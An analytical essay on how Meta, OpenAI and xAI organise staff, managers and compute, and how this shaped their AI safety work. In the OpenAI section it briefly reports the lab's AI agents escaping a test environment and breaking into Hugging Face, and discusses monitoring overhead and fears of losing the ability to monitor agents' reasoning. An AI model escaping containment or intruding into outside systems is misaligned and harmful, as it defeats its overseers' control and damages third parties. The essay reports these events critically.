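Meta's widest spans of control were in Applied AI, the "data engine" unit beside Wang's lab. The founding memo of March 2026 allowed up to 50 employees per manager, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. Maher Saba, who runs the division, first asked for volunteers, but by April he was drafting top engineers from across the company, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the division had around 2,000 people, with about 50 reporting to each manager. Tronco says that Meta reassigned roughly 7,000 people to it, although Meta itself said that "thousands" of transfers were spread over several new teams.

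Posts on X claimed that some teams had gone from eight people per manager to 50, but Meta has not confirmed this, according to People Matters' *After layoffs, Meta turns managers into individual contributor roles amid AI restructuring*. The table compares different numbers of people per manager for a group of 7,000, assuming each manager has 20 hours a week to deal individually with the people they manage. It does not count the head of the division.

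| Span of control | Managers needed | Management layers | Manager's time per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 143 | 2 | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 368 | 2 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 1,001 | 4 | 2½ hours |

Going from eight to 50 reports per manager frees more than 850 people for other work and removes two layers of management. The drawback is most obvious at review time. A manager who spends three hours on each person's performance review needs 24 hours for eight people and 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, for 50.

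In the units that adopted pods, Meta tried to get round this by splitting the manager's job in two. Each unit head was responsible for 30 to 50 people and decided their ratings and promotions, with help from human-resources staff and "AI systems". Pod leads directed the daily work but had no formal authority. One pod lead complained on an internal message board about lacking both a manager's training and access to the tools for rating people. Meta would not explain what the AI systems did, but said people made all decisions on ratings and promotions.

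Dividing the job this way separates knowledge from authority. With 40 people in pods of four, a unit head has ten pods to follow and can't know any of them well. The pod leads know who is doing good work, but they can only report this to the unit head. The same problem arises when a pod lead thinks a launch is unsafe and the rest of the pod wants to go ahead, because only the unit head, who is also responsible for nine other pods, can settle the matter.

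Very small teams have practical problems too. Gergely argues that a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns to respond to alerts, needs at least six people. In a team of 15, each engineer is on call about one week in 15, but in a pod of four, each is on call one week in four. If one of the four is on holiday and another is ill, two people are left to do everything. Gergely accepts that some startups work well with such teams, but says they developed this structure gradually, whereas Meta was trying to make the change within a year by laying off some people and moving others.

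Meta began to back away from these changes within weeks of the layoffs. In June Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that the company had "shaken up" the management structure that gave people stability, and announced that it would aim for about 20 direct reports per manager, according to Financial Express' *‘We did an atrocious job’*. Drafted engineers could also apply for other jobs at Meta. In September the company asked some Applied AI staff who had been managers before their transfer whether they would like to manage again.

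This was only a partial reversal. The request was voluntary, Business Insider's sources mentioned it only in Applied AI, and 20 people per manager is still a wide span. But the correction needs fairly few extra managers. For 7,000 people, going from 50 people per manager to 20 takes about 225 more managers, or 3% of the division, and adds no layers. Each employee gets two and a half times as much of a manager's attention.

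### Research on what managers contribute

Meta's original ratio was extreme even for a flat company. The usual upper limit is considered to be 25 people per manager (Zillman, 2026, *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*). The American average is about half that, and Gallup attributes much of the average's recent rise to growth in the number of teams of 25 or more.

André Spicer, who studies organisations at Bayes Business School in London, told Zillman that Meta's arrangement would "end in tragedy". Spicer puts the best team size at seven people per manager, give or take a few. With many more, junior staff get overlooked, managers burn out, and the loudest people take up most of the manager's time. Large teams also tend to split into smaller groups with unofficial leaders, much as Meta's units did with their pod leads. Yet Spicer thinks flat structures suit expert work, including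 software engineering, where people coordinate with their peers and share professional standards. He also accepts that AI might take over some of a middle manager's work, such as assigning tasks. Office computers led companies to remove many middle managers in the 1980s and 1990s, but the number later grew as companies became more complex.

In 2002, Google tried doing without engineering managers. David Garvin (2013) recounts in *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* that the experiment lasted only a few months, because too many people took their expense claims and personal disputes straight to Larry Page, one of the founders. In 2009 the company began Project Oxygen, a study of whether managers made any difference. Its analysts compared the managers who scored best and worst on performance ratings and staff surveys. Teams with the best managers were happier and lost fewer people.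 The analysts then interviewed managers from both groups and listed eight habits of good managers, with coaching first and technical skill last.

Project Oxygen compared good managers with bad ones, so it provides little evidence about the effects of having fewer managers. Garvin notes that some engineering managers at Google had 30 direct reports, partly to keep the managers from interfering too much. The causation could also be reversed, since a team that is already doing well will probably rate its manager highly.

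Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton (2015) dealt with that problem better in *The Value of Bosses*. They studied a large company whose employees did computer-based service work and often changed supervisors, so they could compare the same person's output under different bosses. Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. However, the work was routine and easy to count, unlike research.

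Saerom Lee's *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022), a study of video game companies, comes closer to the choice Meta faced. It found that more levels of management tended to go with weaker creative results but greater commercial success. Managers seem to hinder new ideas but help people finish things together.

### A small research group and a large company

Project OT combined the claim that a small research group needs few managers with the claim that a large company needs few managers too. The two claims need separate evidence.

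The first claim is plausible, and Meta's bad year doesn't refute it. TBD Lab's members chose to join, work on the same few models and can mostly judge one another's results. They still need someone to settle disputes over direction and chips, which Wang can do, but one leader and a few senior researchers may be enough for a hundred people. DeepSeek seems to work in a similar way.

The second claim has much weaker support. Most of a manager's work in a large company has little to do with choosing experiments. Somebody has to decide promotions, find cover when people leave, and notice when two teams are about to break each other's systems. Smaller teams can add to this work. A thousand people form about 67 teams of 15 but 250 pods of four, so many questions that colleagues used to settle within a team now involve more than one team. Zappos, an online shoe retailer, abolished managers and job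 titles in 2015 and later brought managers back.

Applied AI was not a fair test of the second claim, though. Meta had forced many of its engineers to join just as their colleagues were losing their jobs, and had assigned some of them to write software puzzles to train models. One engineer called it "a gulag". A manager with eight reports could not have made this work interesting, but might have told Saba sooner how unhappy people were.

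The two claims also meet in practice, because TBD Lab relies on Applied AI, and that is where Meta started appointing managers again.

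## OpenAI: who gets compute, and the share promised to safety

OpenAI has hundreds of research projects, and its leaders repeatedly have to choose which ones get compute. In 2023 the company promised a new safety team a fifth of the compute it had secured, but the team got far less and closed within a year.

### How OpenAI divides its chips

OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times article in The Irish Times. At Google Brain, by contrast, every researcher had an allowance of credits.

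In a June interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen explained how the company's leaders rank projects. OpenAI has separate organisations for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, and for alignment and post-training. Leaders choose three to five big bets from each and give them large blocks of compute. They also give managers flexible pools of compute, which managers can use for ideas they believe in or to adjust the official allocations. The interviewer said that leaders go through about 300 projects every one to two months. Chen said that allocating compute is a time to check whether chips and people are assigned to the highest priorities.

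Suppose OpenAI has 100,000 research chips and 300 projects, and gives 80% of the chips to 15 big bets. Each bet gets about 5,300 chips, while the other 285 projects share 20,000, or about 70 each if divided equally. If a convincing test of an idea takes 256 chips, none of the 285 could run one with an equal share. To make such tests possible, managers would have to pick about 78 projects and give the rest nothing.

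Leaders can use this system to back an unusual idea they believe in. Chen's example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Colleagues asked why the company should try something new when its existing methods were working so well. Chen credits Jakub Pachocki, now chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who held the job before him, with the conviction to start. He says it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the project. Researchers with strong evidence can also change the roadmap from below, he says, but they need some compute to get that evidence.

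### Work outside language models

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said leaders often refused requests from researchers working on anything else, or gave them too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

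Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and included hundreds of bottom-up projects.

Both accounts could be true. Research on how language models reason can be long-term and foundational, so OpenAI could spend most of its research compute on it and still turn down nearly everything else. It could also have hundreds of bottom-up projects that each get very little compute. Chen probably meant most of the research compute, because Epoch AI estimates that serving models took about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025.

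Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said that leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff, and that he ended up in a stand-off with Pachocki, who reportedly thought OpenAI's existing designs were more promising. Pachocki may have been right, but even a vice-president of research with a major success behind him could not get the compute he wanted. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI and has since started his own lab.

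### What the 20% referred to

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The goal was to find, within four years, ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, put the potential value at more than $1 billion. Leike told them the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

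The words "to date" limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. The table applies them to a hypothetical company that has secured 100,000 chips at the start and triples its stock every year. For the delayed version, it assumes 1.5% in each of the first three years.

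| Reading of the promise | Chips in each of years 1–3 | Chips in year 4 | Total chip-years | Share of all the company's chips in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0.7% |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1,500 | 15,500 | 20,000 | 0.6% |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get 20% of the original stock every year, four times as much compute as under either of the other readings. Even that would be less than 1% of the company's chips by the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore have kept a promise that sounded like a fifth of its compute while giving the team a very small share.

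### Refused requests and the end of the team

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Four people told The New Yorker that the team got 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

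OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but according to Kahn's sources, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

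The reported 1–2% is consistent with a plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. But The New Yorker reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If that account is accurate, at least one of the executives who allocated the chips did not see the low share as part of a plan that was on schedule.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired and then rehired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's return, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning.

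In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one source said a lack of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI actually dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

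In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then closed the team and gave its remaining 25 or so members other jobs in the company.

### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach, with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", in which researchers learn from each model how to make the next one safer. The company also said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation so they would no longer be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

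This argument has some merit. A method for controlling superintelligence is hard to test when no superintelligence exists, and researchers who work beside the people training a model may find it easier to influence its training. But OpenAI already knew this in July 2023, when it said the problem needed a dedicated team and a large amount of compute.

That summer, five US senators wrote to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to allocate 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

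This commitment is easier to meet than the original. "Safety-related research" could include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which a company would do anyway to sell the chatbot, and "multiple years" has no end date. According to Tech Brew, Altman later told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Checking whether OpenAI has kept the 2024 version of its promise requires knowing which projects it counts.

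### Why a team with staff can still be unable to work

OpenAI's researchers stay on the payroll until somebody decides otherwise, but their teams have to compete for compute again every quarter. Suppose leaders have 1,000 spare chips each month, and five teams ask for 250 each. They rank the requests by how much each would improve the next model, and approve the top four. If the safety team comes fifth every month, it gets nothing all year. This could happen even if every leader sincerely believed that safety deserved a fifth of the compute, because none of them would ever have to vote against that principle.

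Small experiments are also a poor substitute for large ones. The Superalignment team wanted to know whether weaker systems could supervise stronger ones, and testing a small, old model gives limited evidence about a frontier model.

If 20% was worth $1 billion, then the team's 1–2% was worth $50–100 million, or $2–4 million for each of 25 people, which is a lot by academic standards. But a university group with a similar sum could have rented newer chips from a cloud company, while the Superalignment team needed OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI presumably would not let it copy to another company's computers.

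A lab can avoid this by reserving chips that only the safety team may use. Some of those chips will sit idle or do less useful work than they could elsewhere, and other teams will notice. A reserve also needs a rule that leaders can't waive whenever a product is late. The 2023 promise specified a share of compute but apparently included no such rule.

### Safety teams after Superalignment

At least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Miles Brundage announced his departure that October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI also dissolved his team, which had thought about policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for more powerful AI.

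Later pledges were mostly of money. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26% of the company, pledged $25 billion across health and "AI resilience", which includes model safety. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Grants can pay outside researchers but don't give a team inside OpenAI priority for chips.

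In July 2026 OpenAI folded its safety organisation back into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. At the end of the month it also split up the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether several specialists in different teams still amount to a Preparedness team.

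The new arrangement may make it easier for safety specialists to get compute, because a specialist inside the team that builds a model can use chips already assigned to that model, whereas a separate safety team has to apply for its own. The disadvantage is that the specialist's colleagues want to release the model, and there may be nobody outside the team with the time or authority to take the specialist's side.

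Events that summer gave OpenAI strong reasons to spend more on safety. In July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and security.

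Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that monitoring the riskiest work added about 20% to the compute that work used. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 Superalignment promise. If the covered work uses 100 chips, monitoring takes another 20, or a sixth of the combined total. Those 20 chips run existing safeguards and don't necessarily help find better ones. But the overhead has an advantage over the promise, because it grows with the work it covers and the monitoring team doesn't have to ask for it every quarter.

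OpenAI also published figures on how its use of compute changed after it moved Astra into more secure environments. Within a week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). These figures imply that Astra-class models went from about 25% of the compute in the workloads studied to about 11%, while the total fell by only 2%.

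The restriction slowed work on one model but did little to slow the company, which quickly put most of the chips to other uses. This suggests that such restrictions are less of a burden than they look. The figures divide the compute by model rather than by purpose, so some of those other uses may have been safety experiments.

### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

The Superalignment team had little success in asking for chips, but researchers can also put pressure on a company by threatening to leave or by criticising it in public. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, describes how a few elite researchers were influencing OpenAI and its rivals. The best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation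 to keep these researchers.

Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees say they helped bring this about. OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also reacting to a political backlash and to the security incidents. The researchers probably had some influence, but it is hard to separate from these other pressures.

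A company can also concede more easily on politics than on compute. The compute promised to the Superalignment team was worth at least 40 times as much as Brockman's cancelled donation.

The threat to leave works best for people who build the models, because losing an expert in pretraining may make the next model worse, while losing a safety researcher may let it come out sooner. Sutskever was unusual because he helped lead the safety team and was also one of the people most responsible for OpenAI's success. The team's position weakened when he stopped working there.

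Pachocki is in a somewhat similar position. He signed a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, and in September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. As chief scientist, he can do more about this than almost anyone else at OpenAI. But Tworek could not overcome his judgment, and if he has that much influence over both research and safety, his mistakes will affect both.

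Employees don't always use their power for safety, either. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff revolted against the board and helped Altman return. Whatever they thought of the board's reasons, the Superalignment team lost its main advocate as a result.

### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and had publicly expressed alarm about AI. A few weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

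Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that the company had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He also denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

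The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives and denied being the source of a news story about new models that are harder to monitor. Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email but had reported it to an executive.

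OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the letter described. They said the company forgave good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They would not give details, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

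Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. Mowshowitz grants in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company may have legal and ethical reasons for saying little about a dismissal. But the silence does harm even if OpenAI was fully justified. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to say less to outsiders. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would help whether or not their dismissals were justified.

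They had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI had not done so by mid-November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside.

### More influence each, or fewer people to object

One resignation removes 20% of a team of five but only 5% of a team of 20. It is also more likely to leave the smaller team with no expert in some area. Leaders of small teams therefore have more reason to listen to each researcher, which can give researchers more influence, especially if they are hard to replace.

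A smaller team also makes it less likely that anyone will speak up. Suppose everyone on a team can see a problem with a model, and each has a 10% chance of objecting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 88% on a team of 20 but only 41% on a team of five. If a dismissal elsewhere in the company halves each person's chance of objecting, the figures fall to 64% and 23%. People don't decide independently, since one objection may encourage others, but a larger team is still more likely to include someone willing to object first.

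High pay reflects a researcher's bargaining power, but it also gives the researcher more to lose. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was correcting its paperwork.

The dismissals also show how much safety work can depend on a few people. OpenAI had several thousand employees, but two of the three it dismissed had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Their central position gave them influence, but it also meant that removing them could disrupt several safety projects at once, whether or not OpenAI intended to.

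A small staff seems to help safety only when the people with concerns are also the people the company can't do without. Otherwise, the number of staff and their job security probably matter more. Outside assessors can also get objections heard, because their careers don't depend on OpenAI. But they work in an environment that OpenAI controls and need its cooperation to see the models they are assessing.

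## xAI: few managers, much compute and how safety was handled

OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people but could not get the chips it had been promised. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 with 11 others, had plenty of chips and very few people working on safety. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXSI.

### A flat company with a very large data centre

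xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advert, describes a small team with "a flat organizational structure" in which everyone does hands-on work. An advert for a senior manager in Memphis, xAI's *Sr. Manager, Engineering* (2026), uses the same wording, so the company does have managers but expects them to do more than manage.

In July 2025, after an employee advertised for an "AI engineer and researcher", Musk called the distinction between the two false and announced that xAI would refer to everyone as an engineer, according to The American Bazaar. A year later, xAI's *Careers* page was using the term "researchers" again, describing a team of "researchers, engineers, and builders".

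A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* said that staff made many release decisions in a group chat that included the whole company and Musk. He also said that leaders disagreed about which features to prioritise and that infighting sometimes stalled progress. In February 2026 Musk divided the company into four parts, covering the Grok chatbot, coding, video and an AI agent project called Macrohard. He said xAI was reorganising because it had reached a certain scale, according to RTÉ's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO*. He told staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

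xAI was certainly fast at building data centres. It installed 100,000 chips at Colossus, its site in Memphis, in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. For comparison, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data centre at about two years, though xAI saved time by reusing an old factory. By December 2025 the lab was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, on Epoch AI's estimate.

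The number of people sharing those chips is much less certain. SpaceX had over 22,000 full-time employees in March 2026, but that includes the people who build its rockets and satellites. xAI's own staff included hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers and don't direct experiments. Dividing OpenAI's compute in December 2025 by its staff the following March gives roughly 390 H100-equivalents per employee. xAI would have had more than that if it had fewer than about 1,600 staff.

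Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use some of the chips at Colossus, according to The Decoder. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, that would pay for about 850,000 chips. SpaceX has told investors that it intends to sell "excess capacity" to other companies too. These deals suggest that a shortage of compute was not Grok's main problem, although a company may rent out chips that its own researchers want, as Google did.

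In November 2025 xAI's best model was just behind Gemini 3 Pro on LMArena. The following July, Musk admitted Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better" than xAI's new Grok 4.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*. Grok 4.5 scored 53% on DeepSWE 1.1, a test of fixing real software bugs, behind Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But it was cheaper than several rivals and beat GPT-5.5 on another coding test. In November 2026 a later version, Grok 4.8, was still in training. Musk said rewriting the software for reinforcement learning and inference from scratch had taken extra time, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*.

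A second former employee thought xAI was too cautious in its research. "Everything is a catch-up," he said. "There's almost zero risky bet." If he is right, xAI gave its researchers a lot of compute but not the freedom to explore that is supposed to make compute valuable.

All 11 of Musk's xAI co-founders had reportedly left by March 28, 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). They included Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). The Macrohard project reportedly stopped when its leader, Toby Pohlen, left weeks after his appointment. Musk presented the departures as part of a planned reorganisation (Fortune, 2026) and said that xAI had not been built right the first time.

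### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok's first safety scandals involved its system prompt, the instructions that xAI adds to each conversation before the user's first message. Anyone with the right access can change the prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and the change can affect every user at once.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed the line after users complained. Babuschkin blamed a recruit from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. But the change reached the public only because nobody else had to approve it.

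On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies, and that it had reversed the change. The person had circumvented the company's "existing code review process for prompt changes".

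In a code review, at least one colleague reads and approves an employee's change before it goes live. Many companies enforce this with software, so that nobody can publish a change alone. xAI did not explain who reviewed its prompts or how somebody bypassed the review. Either the software did not enforce the rule or at least one employee had enough access to override it.

xAI promised three changes, according to VentureBeat. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the second could prevent another unauthorised change. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a bad one after it goes live. Round-the-clock monitoring also takes more staff than it may seem to. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one person on duty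 takes more than four people working 40 hours each. xAI's whole AI safety team had two or three people for most of that year, so the monitors presumably came from somewhere else.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and compared itself to Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model. It said the update had been live for about 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X's users. xAI had promised better checks two months earlier, so either its reviewers approved a harmful update or the update took a route that the checks did not cover. Members of Congress asked xAI which had happened. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) also asked what checks the company had added since May.

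Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a lawsuit that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety. He was particularly worried that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. xAI and SpaceX had not commented when 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported the case in June. No court has ruled on his claims.

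xAI's safety documents sometimes arrived late. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a day after the worst of the antisemitic posts, but did not publish the model card, a short account of the model's safety tests, until August 20. xAI (2025) set out a broader policy for handling serious risks, including catastrophic ones, in a framework dated December 30, 2025, which it says complies with California's new transparency law. By then, Grok was producing sexualised images of real people on a huge scale.

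### Sexualised images on X

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on more than half a dozen former employees and internal documents to trace how this happened.

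X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that xAI's tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A worker on Grok's image generator said that requests to "undress" people had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. X's existing filters were little help because they detected child abuse material by comparing images with a database of known ones, which a newly edited photograph would not match.

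xAI's size and structure probably made things worse. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that rivals such as OpenAI had dozens of people doing the work that two or three did at xAI, although the xAI team dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons and may not have been responsible for images. X's safety staff also struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. If xAI had had clear lines of responsibility, it would have been somebody's job to receive that warning. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, just as the editing tools were reaching X.

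But hiring more reviewers would not have been enough. If checking an image takes ten seconds, checking 3 million takes about 8,300 hours, or 95 people working eight hours a day for all 11 days, and that covers only the images that turned out to be sexualised. The company needed one person with enough authority to delay the launch until Grok refused such requests.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixed any bug that let users trick it. X then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only in places where such images were illegal, and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. The Post found that American users could still make such images in the app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff. An undated xAI advert for a *Manager, Safety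 Operations* describes a fairly conventional management job, which involves mentoring a team, reviewing its performance and overseeing its handling of appeals.

### Too few people, or leaders who disliked restrictions

Musk wanted Grok to have fewer restrictions from the start, which could explain the image scandal without reference to staff numbers or management layers. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports a former employee's claim that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged". In 2025 he pressed staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI asked staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual material, and dropped earlier advice to skip such material. The scandal also brought in users, with Grok's average daily downloads 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in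 the same part of December.

A safety team of fifty might have written better warnings, but the same leaders might still have ignored them. Musk has more power to ignore such warnings than most chief executives. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of its shareholders' votes after it went public in 2026, enough to choose the whole board.

Musk's preferences probably also explain why there were so few safety staff. The engineering team that fought spam and illegal content at X had more than 100 people before he bought the company in 2022. Wayt reports in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* that the team had already shrunk to fewer than 20 when X laid off half of them. If the same person cuts the safety staff and loosens the rules, small safety teams and loose rules will occur together even if staff numbers make little difference.

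Failures that Musk had no reason to want can help separate the explanations. The May 2025 prompt change is one, if we accept xAI's account that it was unauthorised. It embarrassed the company, and an enforced review could have stopped it whatever Musk thought about restrictions.

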